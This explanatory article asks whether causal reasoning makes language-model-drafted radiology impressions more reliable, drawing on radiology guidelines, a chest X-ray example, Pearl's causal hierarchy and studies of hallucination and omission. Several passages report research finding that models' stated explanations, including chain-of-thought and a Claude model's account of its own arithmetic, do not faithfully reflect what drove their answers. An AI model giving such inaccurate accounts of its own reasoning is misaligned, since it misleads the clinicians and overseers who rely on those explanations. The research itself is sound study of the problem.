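# Can causal reasoning make clinical impressions written by language models more reliable?

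## What is a clinical impression, and what would it mean to reason about causes in one?

A clinical impression is the short conclusion that a clinician draws from findings, which are what the clinician observed in an image, an examination or a test before interpreting it. A radiology report has a separate section for each. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, the findings section describes what the images show in anatomical and radiological terms. The impression then gives a specific diagnosis when possible, a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings) when appropriate, and any further tests that would help to confirm the diagnosis. The College notes that interpretation can appear anywhere in a report. For example, a findings section might state that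 fluid fills the right side of the chest, which is a conclusion drawn from observing that this side is white on the image.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft impressions fluently. Some researchers and companies say nobody should trust these drafts unless they rest on explicit reasoning about causes. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "reasoning about causes" means, because people use the phrase for at least three things.

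The assessment in a medical note serves the same purpose as a radiologist's impression. Many clinicians write their notes under four headings: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician sees or measures), assessment and plan. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, the assessment combines the subjective and objective evidence into a diagnosis. Its differential lists possible diagnoses from most to least likely, explains that order, and includes less likely conditions that could harm the patient. Radiologists give shorter differentials. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) favours a few likely and relevant diagnoses over a textbook list. Radiologists can narrow the list this way if the referring clinician has told them enough about the patient. The American list of what belongs in an impression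 doesn't include the reasons behind the diagnosis, so a good human impression may give a conclusion without explaining it.

### Who acts on an impression

In radiology, the person who writes the impression usually leaves treatment to the referring clinician. The American College of Radiology considers that clinician responsible for obtaining the results and acting on them, so it matters which part of the report the clinician reads.

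Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026), in *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, surveyed 1,253 French physicians about CT and MRI reports. While 81% said they always read the conclusion, only 37.5% said the same of the findings, and 17.4% said they read only the conclusion. Another 31.8% said they decide whether to read the findings after seeing the conclusion. The survey counts this group among the 60.3% who read the whole report, which seems to overstate how many do. A reader who turns to the findings only when the conclusion looks worrying will not catch a conclusion that is wrongly reassuring. More than half (55.7%) said they copy the conclusion word for word into their own records, so an error in it can persist there.

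Only 7.4% of the physicians invited to the survey replied, and most of those were under 35, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. A smaller 2026 survey, *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, found that 23 of 59 clinicians mainly read the impression of neuroradiology reports. But 37 of the 59 said they always look at the images themselves, which gives them a second chance to notice a mistake.

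Both surveys rely on what clinicians say they do. An older study, *Follow-up of incidental pulmonary nodules and the radiology report* (2013), tracked what they actually did after emergency chest scans turned up lung nodules by chance. Of 96 nodules that needed follow-up under published guidelines, 28 got it. None of the 12 nodules that the radiologist had mentioned only in the findings were followed up. Twelve is a small sample, and even explicit instructions to follow up worked only 29% of the time (19 of 65). Still, the result fits the surveys: clinicians are less likely to act on something that the impression leaves out.

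### How a language model writes one

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. This procedure does not require the model to write down a reason for anything.

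Developers fine-tune a general model for a particular job by training it further on examples that pair an input with the output they want. For impressions, the obvious examples are past reports, with the findings as the input and the radiologist's impression as the output. Mamdouh, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation*, distinguish systems of this sort, which condense text that a radiologist has already written, from systems that write a report directly from the image. In both cases, fine-tuning teaches the model which phrases and hedges radiologists tend to use in which circumstances. The model also learns a fair amount of real medicine, since regularities in reports partly reflect regularities in patients. But it is trained to match what a radiologist wrote, not what a biopsy later showed. If radiologists seldom wrote down their reasons, the model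 also gets little practice at writing them. The result is fluent pattern-based text, which comes from learned regularities of wording and has no stated or checked reasons for its conclusions.

Such text may still have reasoning behind it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, while it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model wrote "Austin" straight away, but internal activity representing Texas linked Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced that activity with the pattern representing California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The model had therefore taken an intermediate step that it didn't write down, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside it. Their method gives them a satisfying picture for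 only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. A user can ask for one with an instruction such as "think step by step", or developers can train the model to produce one by default. Each written step becomes part of the model's input for the next token, so it can change the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought before answering. *Critique of impure reason*, a 2025 review of medical language models, gives OpenAI's o1 series as its example. Training a reasoning model often begins with worked examples of reasoning and continues with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

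### An opaque chest

Suppose the findings on a chest X-ray are complete opacification of the right side of the chest and a shift of the mediastinum to the right. The whole right side is white, where a normal lung would look mostly black because it is full of air. The mediastinum, the central compartment of the chest that holds the heart, the great vessels and the windpipe, has moved towards the white side.

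One draft impression reads "large right pleural effusion", meaning a large collection of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. This would be the best guess from the word "opacification" alone. *Opaque hemithorax* (Marchiori, Hochhegger and Zanetti, 2017) lists large effusions as the most frequent cause of a completely white side of the chest, so the two terms should often occur together across many past reports. Another draft reads: "Collapse of the right lung, perhaps behind an obstructing lesion. A large effusion would have pushed the mediastinum to the left."

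The collapse draft is the right one because a collapsed lung leaves room for the mediastinum to move into, whereas fluid takes up room and pushes it away. Marchiori and colleagues sort the possible causes by the direction of this shift, with the windpipe as the best marker of position. A shift away from the white side suggests a large effusion or, especially in children, a large mass. A shift towards it means that the side has lost volume, because the lung has collapsed, surgeons removed it or it never developed. Collapse in adults most often comes from a tumour that blocks the bronchus, the airway into the lung.

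Their own patient was a 69-year-old man with a cough and worsening breathlessness. His X-ray mirrored the example, with the left side of the chest white and the mediastinum shifted to the left. He had no surgical scar and no history of an operation, which ruled out removal of the lung. An earlier normal X-ray ruled out a lung that had never developed. The remaining explanation was a collapsed lung, and when the doctors passed a camera into the airways, they found a tumour completely blocking the left main bronchus.

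Radiopaedia's *Question 2290*, from an online radiology reference, applies the same rule to the two most common causes, effusion and complete collapse. Of the two, only effusion shifts the mediastinum to the opposite side. But in the case in Radiopaedia's *Hemithorax white-out*, a large effusion lay over a collapsed lung, the push and the pull cancelled out, and the windpipe stayed in the midline. So a shift to the right does not rule out fluid on the right, but it does make fluid alone a poor explanation. Ultrasound or CT can usually tell fluid from a solid mass, but until somebody orders one, the clinician acts on the impression, planning to drain a suspected effusion or looking for a tumour if they suspect a blocked bronchus.

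Ordinary fine-tuning could also teach a model to write the collapse draft, without any special method for causal reasoning, if enough past reports pair a shift towards the white side with the word "collapse".

### Three meanings of "causal reasoning"

The collapse draft contains what a radiologist would probably call reasoning about causes. It gives a causal explanation, a statement of which condition produced which finding and by what mechanism. Its last sentence is a counterfactual, a claim about what the X-ray would have shown if one thing had been different. This kind of reasoning works backwards from effects to the cause that would best explain them, and *Critique of impure reason* lists it as abductive reasoning.

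Someone who builds language models may mean instead that the model wrote a chain of thought before it answered. Someone who audits them may want to explain the model's answer rather than the state of the patient's lung, by identifying which words in the findings, or which internal steps, caused the model to write "collapse" and not "effusion".

A text can have any of these without the others. If a model wrote the collapse draft without a chain of thought, the draft would still have a correct causal explanation of the patient's findings, but it would contain nothing about the model.

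Suppose a model writes "The right side is completely opaque. The most common cause of this is a large effusion. The patient therefore has a large effusion" before giving its impression. This chain of thought is orderly, but its conclusion about the patient is wrong because it leaves out the shift. The steps also may not show how the model produced its impression, since it might have written "effusion" whatever steps came first.

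Or suppose that an engineer attaches a note to the effusion draft that says, "The words 'complete opacification' produced this answer, and the direction of the shift had no effect on it." The engineer can check this with an ablation test, which removes one piece of evidence to see whether the answer changes. If the model still writes "effusion" without the shift, but stops writing it without the opacification, the note is a fair account of what caused the model's answer, even though the diagnosis is wrong and there is no chain of thought.

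These drafts are invented, but real models do something similar. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Their explanations were often less faithful to what had driven the answer when the answer was correct than when it was incorrect.

Researchers also conflate these meanings. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o sort them by how much they relied on it, with extra manual checks for high-stakes fields. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 (40%) built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written chain shows what a model computed, compared with 21.7% of papers across all fields.

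### Reliability, plausibility and faithfulness

An impression is reliable to the degree that it is correct, is supported by the record, covers what matters and stays the same when irrelevant wording changes. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) include accuracy, support and completeness among their criteria for judging the reasoning visible in a model's response. They have not yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores.

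They count a conclusion as supported if it can be defensibly inferred from the record, even if the record doesn't state it. An impression has to go beyond the findings, or there would be no point in writing it. For example, "perhaps behind an obstructing lesion" is supported because it is a defensible inference with a suitable hedge. A previous lung operation that appears nowhere in the record is unsupported, however well it would explain the X-ray.

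An impression can be correct but incomplete. "Collapse of the right lung" would be correct, but it leaves out the possible obstruction, which is what the clinician most needs to investigate. Stability applies only to changes in wording that make no medical difference. The impression should stay the same if "white-out" replaces "complete opacification", but it should change if the mediastinum shifts to the left instead of the right.

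Reliability is a property of the impression, while plausibility and faithfulness are properties of the explanation that comes with it. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what actually determined the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers do harm when they confuse the two. The engineer's note about the effusion draft is faithful but not plausible, because no radiologist would find it a convincing reason to diagnose an effusion.

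Barez and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Its internal activity showed that it had relied partly on something closer to a lookup table. The method it described is correct, but the description leaves out part of what the model did.

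Suppose a model writes the collapse draft and gives the shift as its reason. Barez and colleagues would count that explanation as faithful only if the shift made a difference to the answer and the explanation left out nothing else important. If the referral form mentioned a known lung tumour, and the model would have written "collapse" because of that alone, the explanation is unfaithful, even though its radiology is sound. They also prefer the reasoning to be logically correct but do not require it, since a model can reason badly and a faithful explanation would have to show that.

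Readers cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A panel of radiologists who approve of an explanation have therefore measured only its plausibility. Better decisions by people who see the explanation don't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

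Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They would rather ask whether explanations are faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. By that standard, a model's explanations might be faithful enough for completely white chest images but not for small nodules.

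## Why might reasoning about causes make an impression more reliable?

The case for basing impressions on causal reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. A diagnosis is an answer to the question of what produced the patient's findings.
2. The patterns of wording that a language model learns record which findings and conclusions usually occur together.
3. What usually occurs together is a poor guide to what produced the findings when the disease is rare, when the patient has several conditions at once, or when the patients differ from those behind the training reports.
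4. A reader can check a stated mechanism, whereas a bare conclusion offers nothing to check.

If all of this holds, a draft based on causal reasoning should be right more often than fluent text based on patterns, at least in hard cases, and its mistakes should be easier to spot. These benefits are separate, because a system could reason well about causes without showing its reasoning.

Companies make the same argument to doctors. A typical example is *Why Generative AI Isn't Enough*, by Elena Ikonomovska, published in MedCity News in June 2026. She writes that language models predict plausible clinical statements and do not work from "causal biological logic". A model might state that the hormone DHEA is a precursor of both cortisol and the sex hormones. This sounds plausible, but the body doesn't make cortisol from DHEA. She cites a survey in which 91.8% of clinicians who use AI had encountered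 confident, plausible errors of this kind, and 84.7% thought the errors could harm patients. She proposes AI that grounds each output in validated mechanisms and shows the pathway.

Ikonomovska is co-founder and chief executive of Diadia Health, which offers clinicians a "causal reasoning health platform", so she has a direct interest in the conclusion. The article was published through a programme that lets anyone publish on the site. She gives survey figures showing that clinicians run into errors, but no comparison in which a causal system made fewer.

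### What a diagnosis asks

Diagnosis looks a lot like what philosophers call inference to the best explanation. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who set it out in three steps. Somebody observes a surprising fact. If a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be unsurprising. So there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

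This standard is easy to meet. A large effusion or a collapsed lung would make a completely white right chest unsurprising, so Peirce's steps give reason to suspect both. Gilbert Harman, who introduced inference to the best explanation in 1965, argued that we should infer the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals do. In the chest example, collapse is the better explanation because it also accounts for the shift of the mediastinum. Harman thought the judgement depended on considerations such as simplicity, plausibility and how much a hypothesis explains, but he declined to define them exactly.

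Peter Lipton later split the process into two stages: producing a short list of candidates, then choosing between them. A diagnosis can go wrong at either stage. If nobody puts collapse on the list, it can't be chosen, however carefully the candidates are compared.

*Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) defines diagnosis as identifying the diseases most likely to be causing the patient's symptoms, given the medical history. The paper's example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients, so this one may well have it, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. A good doctor would suggest something like angina, which is chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart.

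The definition fits radiology less well. A lung nodule found by chance on a scan for chest pain did not cause the pain, so a radiologist who reported only the causes of the complaint would leave it out. But the nodule belongs in the impression because it is itself a finding that needs an explanation. Some diagnoses also don't identify an underlying cause. Nephrotic syndrome, for example, means that damaged kidneys are leaking protein into the urine, and the doctor still has to find out what damaged the kidneys. So diagnosis is still mostly a search for what produced the findings, provided that "findings" covers everything the clinician observed and not just the symptom that brought the patient in.

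### How physicians reason

If diagnosing means looking for causes, we might expect doctors to reason about causes when they diagnose. In *Causal Reasoning in Medicine*, Kuipers and Kassirer (1984) gave physicians a one-page case, recorded them thinking aloud about it, and then questioned them. The patient had nephrotic syndrome, which usually makes the face and legs swell, but this patient had no swelling.

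The paper analyses one transcript, in which a second-year resident explained the usual swelling through a chain of causes. Protein in the blood draws water in from the surrounding tissues. When the kidneys leak protein, the blood has less of it, the pull weakens, and more water stays in the tissues. Kuipers and Kassirer fill in the rest of the chain from physiology. Blood volume falls, the kidneys respond by retaining salt and therefore water, and much of this extra fluid also ends up in the tissues.

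This patient had chosen a low-salt diet, so the kidneys had little salt to retain and the swelling never developed. Somebody who knew only that nephrotic syndrome and swelling go together might have doubted the diagnosis, while knowing the mechanism would have let them see why the swelling was missing. This is the kind of advantage that causal reasoning is supposed to offer.

The resident used hardly any numbers and reasoned mostly with directions such as "decreased" and "easier". Kuipers and Kassirer showed that this kind of reasoning can be precise enough for a computer to carry out. Their program started from a low protein level and used only comparisons with normal and directions of change to derive that the tissues would settle with too much fluid.

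The study is thin evidence, though, that doctors *reach* diagnoses this way. It covers one resident, and the researchers picked out the passages in which the resident was explaining the illness. They chose a resident over a senior doctor because experienced physicians, they write, have "compiled" their knowledge, so that a long chain of inference shrinks to a single association. A novice fails at a hard problem, a resident solves it slowly, and "the master sees the answer immediately".

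Patel and Groen found a related pattern in physicians' explanations of a case. Those who got the diagnosis right reasoned forward from the findings, through a network of causal rules, to the disease, while those who got it wrong tended to start with a broad hypothesis and then return to the text to fit the findings to that hypothesis. In another study, Patel, Arocha and Groen had cardiologists, psychiatrists and surgeons explain cases from inside and outside their own fields. The specialists reasoned forward about the familiar parts of a case, but either ignored the unfamiliar parts or explained them by working back from a hypothesis.

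This evidence counts against the idea that a good diagnosis requires spelling out the mechanism. It doesn't show that starting from a hypothesis leads to mistakes, since a difficult case could produce both the hypothesis and the wrong answer. Experts seem to manage quite well on associations most of the time. But they may also know the chain of causes behind an association, and can work through it when a patient with nephrotic syndrome has no swelling. A language model trained on experts' reports could learn the associations without learning the causes behind them.

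### What associations leave out

Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels, and his own table illustrates each of them with a medical question:

- **Association** concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another. What does a symptom tell me about a disease? In symbols this is P(disease | symptom), the probability of the disease given the symptom.
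- **Intervention** concerns what would happen if somebody acted. If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache? Pearl writes this as P(headache | do(aspirin)), where "do" means that somebody makes the patient take aspirin, as opposed to just noticing who took it.
- **Counterfactual** questions look back at a particular case. Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? To answer, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened to the same person without the aspirin.

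An answer at a higher level can settle questions at a lower level, but not the reverse. Richens and colleagues give an example from hospital data. Doctors treated pneumonia more aggressively in patients who also had asthma, which lowered the death rate in that group, so asthma was associated with survival in the records. A system that learned this association and recommended gentler treatment for asthmatics could cause deaths, because it would be using information about association to answer a question about intervention.

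Experiments don't settle counterfactual questions either. Researchers can show in a trial that a drug works on average, but Pearl points out that they cannot rerun the trial on the people who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved more generally that data from one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels open. Researchers can sometimes answer those questions by adding assumptions about the mechanism, such as a diagram of what causes what.

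Pearl concludes that machine learning systems based only on associations cannot reason about new actions or causal explanations. I don't think this conclusion can be applied directly to language models. Although they learn which words tend to follow which, the medical text they learn from isn't a table of raw observations.

Textbooks state mechanisms, trial reports give the results of interventions, and radiologists write that a tumour caused a collapse. A model trained on such text can pick up other people's causal assumptions, which Bareinboim and colleagues say the raw data lack. Their theorem therefore neither rules out nor guarantees correct causal answers from a language model. In *LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine?*, Mathur, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked the medical model OpenBioLLM whether hypertension at the start of a pregnancy causes new hypertension during it, and the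 model fluently but wrongly answered yes.

### When the likeliest condition is not the likeliest cause

Invented figures make the emphysema example easier to follow. Suppose a patient has chest pain with three possible sources. Hypertension (high blood pressure) affects 40% of such patients and causes chest pain in 1% of those who have it. Pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, affects 2% and causes chest pain in 70% of those who have it. Everything else together causes chest pain in 2% of patients.

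A "noisy-OR" model combines these figures by assuming that the pain appears if at least one cause triggers it, and that each cause succeeds or fails independently of the others. A patient is free of pain only if every cause fails:

P(no pain) = 0.98 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.01) × (1 − 0.02 × 0.70) = 0.98 × 0.996 × 0.986 = 0.9624

So the probability of pain is 1 − 0.9624, or about 0.0376. The associative question is how likely each condition is, given the pain. To answer it, take the chance of pain in people with the condition, multiply by how common the condition is, and divide by the overall chance of pain:

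- Hypertension: 0.40 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.986) = 0.01735, and 0.01735 ÷ 0.0376 is about 46%.
- Embolism: 0.02 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.996 × 0.30) = 0.01414, and 0.01414 ÷ 0.0376 is about 38%.

Hypertension is the most probable diagnosis, but 40% of these patients have it even before the pain is taken into account. The pain hardly changes that estimate, while it raises the probability of an embolism from 2% to 38%.

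The counterfactual question is whether the pain would have been absent if somebody had cured the condition. Answering it takes three steps: use the evidence to update the probabilities of what triggered the pain, switch the condition off, and work out whether the pain would remain. With a single symptom, this reduces to the chance that the condition was present, that it triggered the pain, and that nothing else did:

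- Embolism: 0.02 × 0.70 × 0.98 × 0.996 = 0.01367, and 0.01367 ÷ 0.0376 is about 36%.
- Hypertension: 0.40 × 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.986 = 0.00387, and 0.00387 ÷ 0.0376 is about 10%.

Curing the embolism is therefore about three and a half times as likely to remove the pain as curing the hypertension, although the patient is more likely to have hypertension. In 52% of these patients, something other than these two conditions caused the pain by itself, so neither cure would help.

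The model is also easy to adapt to a different group of patients. If 10% of patients on a ward have an embolism, perhaps because they have just had surgery, we change only that figure, and the probability of an embolism given pain rises from 38% to 77%. The chance that an embolism causes pain stays at 70%. A system that had only memorised the 38% would give about half the correct probability on this ward.

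### Counterfactual diagnosis on a larger scale

Richens and colleagues compared the same two ways of ranking diseases, using a model with hundreds of diseases, symptoms and risk factors. The model was a Bayesian network, not a language model. In the network, arrows run from risk factors to diseases and from diseases to symptoms, and doctors and epidemiologists supplied the probabilities for how strongly each one affects the next. An earlier version of the paper, *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), gives the noisy-OR formula, including the term for causes outside the model.

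The associative algorithm ranked diseases by how likely the patient was to have them. The counterfactual algorithm used the same network but ranked each disease by its "expected sufficiency", the number of symptoms expected to remain if every other cause were removed. The researchers also tried "expected disablement", the number of symptoms expected to disappear if the disease were cured. The two measures gave almost identical results, as they do in the chest pain example, where the embolism scores 37% on sufficiency and 36% on disablement.

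For the test, a panel of doctors wrote 1,671 vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary patients who each had a known disease. Another 44 doctors diagnosed at least 50 vignettes each, listing as many diseases as they liked. The algorithms produced lists of the same length. The doctors included the true disease 71.40% of the time on average. The associative algorithm did so 72.52% of the time and the counterfactual algorithm 77.26%, which put it ahead of 32 of the 44 doctors.

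Most of this gain came from longer lists. When each algorithm could name only one disease, the counterfactual algorithm was 2.5% more accurate than the associative one, but with lists of more than five diseases, it missed the true disease about 30% less often. It ranked the true disease higher than the associative algorithm did in 24.7% of vignettes and lower in 1.9%. The advantage was larger for rarer diseases. The counterfactual algorithm ranked the true disease higher in about 15% of vignettes about very common diseases, 29.2% for rare ones and 32.9% for very rare ones.

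This is good evidence that association and causation differ most in rare diseases, and that reasoning about causes helps if you already have a decent model of them. There are reasons not to conclude much more from it. Each vignette described a typical presentation of one disease, so the right answer was always the disease that had caused the symptoms, which favors an algorithm that ranks diseases as causes. No real patients took part. All three researchers worked at Babylon Health, a London company that used a different disease model in its own diagnosis and triage product.

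The bigger difficulty is that a language model learns from different data than the associative algorithm does. When a patient with hypertension has chest pain, doctors don't usually write "hypertension" as the explanation, because they have already considered what caused the pain. A model trained on their impressions learns from those judgments, so it may benefit from the doctors' causal reasoning when a combination of findings is common. It has far fewer examples to learn from when the combination is rare. The gain of nearly five percentage points is therefore weak evidence of how much a language model would improve by reasoning about causes, or by consulting an attached causal model.

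A causal model can also have the causes wrong. In a noisy-OR network, one disease can never cancel a symptom that another disease produces. But in a Radiopaedia case, a large effusion left the windpipe in the midline because the lung beneath it had collapsed, which offset the shift. A noisy-OR network would count the missing shift as evidence against the real effusion, even if the counterfactuals were computed carefully.

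### Is a stated mechanism worth having?

A stated mechanism gives the reader something to check. The collapse draft includes the claim that a large effusion would have pushed the mediastinum to the left, and anyone with the X-ray can see which way it moved. An endocrinologist who reads that the body makes cortisol from DHEA can compare this with the known pathway. But these checks depend on current medical knowledge of the mechanism being correct.

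Reasoning about causes doesn't always make an impression more reliable. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The reasoning was sensible, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often. This mistake was about treatment, not diagnosis, but an impression can also rest on a plausible but mistaken explanation, and a reader who believes the same explanation will approve it.

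Doctors also use some treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anybody worked out how it relieves pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) uses such gaps in medical knowledge to question the demand for explanations. London says that fully justifying a recommendation means showing how it follows from a "domain model" of the causal relationships involved. Where medicine has no dependable model of this kind, London argues, tested accuracy can matter more than explanation. Insisting on an explainable system could then mean missing diagnoses that a more accurate one would have caught.

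This is a serious objection to *requiring* causal explanations, but a much weaker one to trying causal reasoning as a way to get better answers. By London's own standard, causal drafts would be preferable if tests showed they were more accurate. The objection also has less force for a white chest X-ray, where the mechanics are simple and well understood, than for many chronic illnesses.

The choice of test also matters, because an average score can hide the cases in which causal reasoning should help. In Richens and colleagues' study, the difference between the algorithms was small for the top-ranked disease but large lower in the list and in rare diseases. A developer who looked only at the top-ranked disease might have concluded that causal reasoning was not worth the effort.

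Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply to critics who call the preference for explainable systems a "lethal prejudice" because it may reduce accuracy. They argue that a preference for accurate but opaque systems could also lead to deaths, because patients benefit from a system only through how doctors and patients interpret and use its output. A correct draft impression does no good if the clinician misunderstands it or overrules it because it gives no reason. Researchers would have to measure how often this happens, and the argument holds only if explanations improve what clinicians do.

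The kind of explanation the clinician gets also matters. In a *Science* article reported by the trade publication HealthExec, Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues warn that "explainable" AI typically means adding a simpler function that approximates the outputs of an opaque one. A doctor who checks the simpler function has not checked the system that made the diagnosis.

In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. A tool that drafts impressions for a radiologist to sign does not act on its own. The signature gives more protection if the radiologist looks at the image again before signing than if they only read the draft and find that it sounds right.

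## How do impressions written without stated reasoning fail, and how often?

Draft impressions go wrong in at least seven ways, and causal reasoning could help with only some of them. Suppose again that the right side of the chest is completely white and the mediastinum has shifted to the right. This time the findings also mention a small nodule in the left lung and a slightly curved spine. The patient has never had a chest X-ray before.

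| Failure | What the draft says | Could causal reasoning catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | "Several right rib fractures", which appear nowhere in the findings | Only if the invention clashes with another finding |
| Comparison with a scan that doesn't exist | "Worse than on the previous X-ray" | No |
| Wrong side | "Collapse of the left lung" | Rarely, since this is usually a copying error |
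| Omission | "Collapse of the right lung", and nothing else | It could bring up a possible obstruction, but not the nodule |
| Exhaustive listing without priorities | Nine points, with the curved spine first and the collapse seventh | Partly, by grouping findings that share a cause |
| Premature closure | "Collapse due to lung cancer", although other things can block an airway | Yes |
| Familiar diagnosis that the details count against | "Large right pleural effusion" | Yes |

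### Mismatches with the record

Invented findings, invented comparisons and left-right errors are all hallucinations, meaning content that is false or that the record doesn't support. Someone with no medical training could find many of them by checking the draft against the findings.

In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025), Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues counted such errors in impressions of mechanical thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads a catheter into a blocked brain artery and removes the clot. They fine-tuned seven models on 1,900 German reports from the Charité hospital in Berlin, then gave the models only the findings from 100 other reports. A radiology resident checked the impressions from the four best models and consulted a senior neuroradiologist about discrepancies.

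All four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, BioMistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) hallucinated in 23% to 25% of their impressions. The most common error was naming the wrong side, with 51 cases across the four models, followed by naming the wrong vessel, with 35. One impression described a successful procedure as unsuccessful. These are small models, which the researchers compressed further to save memory, so the rate may be much lower for larger models. Nobody counted the same errors in the radiologists' own impressions.

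Comparing the impression with the findings catches the error when the findings have "left" and the impression has "right". But if the radiologist typed the wrong side in the findings, the model will copy it and the two will match. Causal reasoning can then help only if something else in the record points to the correct side. For example, a clot on the left side of the brain usually weakens the right side of the body, so if the patient's right arm is weak, the clot is probably on the left. A model that sees only the findings from the procedure may not have such evidence.

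Comparisons with earlier scans that don't exist come largely from the training data. Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one, so phrases such as "new from prior exam" are common in their reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) explained in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* that models trained on these reports learn to refer to earlier reports that don't exist. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of the reports that a model called RadTex wrote from chest X-rays contained such a reference. When the researchers deleted sentences that mentioned earlier reports from the training data and retrained the model, hallucinated references fell by 99.8%, but the model's score for identifying diseases also fell by 4.0%.

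Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, found the same problem in a newer medical model, MedGemma-4B. They fine-tuned it to write impressions from chest X-rays, gave it no earlier scans, and searched its output for 33 words and phrases that suggest a comparison, such as "new", "stable" and "worsened". Of 3,955 impressions, 43.8% contained at least one. When they trained the model with clinical context, including earlier scans where available, the share fell to 25.8% on the same test.

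A keyword count is crude, because a radiologist can call a patient's condition "stable" or an infection "developing" without comparing two scans. Some patients also had earlier scans that the researchers withheld, so some of the comparisons may have been right by luck. Still, both groups reduced the problem by changing the training data, without training the model on causes. It isn't clear that causal reasoning would have helped, since an effusion that has grown is medically plausible. To avoid the error, the model only needs information about whether there is an earlier scan.

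Causal reasoning could catch some invented findings. If a draft adds a large right effusion to a chest whose mediastinum has moved to the right, the combination is unlikely, because a large effusion usually pushes the mediastinum away from it. Invented rib fractures would be plausible in the same chest, so only a comparison with the findings would expose them.

It is hard to give a single hallucination rate because studies measure hallucinations differently and the rate depends on the task. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* that 8% to 15% is typical in medical imaging, but they note that some studies count only whether a hallucination is present while others grade its severity. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), an open-weight model only had to rearrange existing reports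 into templates, and residents found unsupported content in 1.0% of 513 X-ray reports and 1.5% of 407 CT reports.

### Leaving things out, or putting everything in

Even in that simple task, the model's worst reports mostly left information out. Among the 50 lowest-scoring X-ray reports and the 50 lowest-scoring CT reports, the main error was incomplete copying in 63 and hallucination in only 4.

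Omissions were also common in the thrombectomy impressions. Of the 100 test reports, 53 contained important additional information, such as a complication. The models mentioned it in 25% to 38% of these cases. Gemma, which did best, got it completely right in 10 of the 53. In one case, the patient had bled during the procedure, but the models wrote that there had been no complications. The models had learned from radiologists' original impressions, some of which were also incomplete.

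*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) concludes that long generated texts fail more often by omission than by fabrication, and that early evidence suggests the same is true in medicine. The omitted items can be important. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ismail and colleagues, who wrote five deliberately difficult clinical scenarios and 184 criteria for a good answer. Leading models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those that were critical for safety. More than half of the critical criteria were not met by any model.

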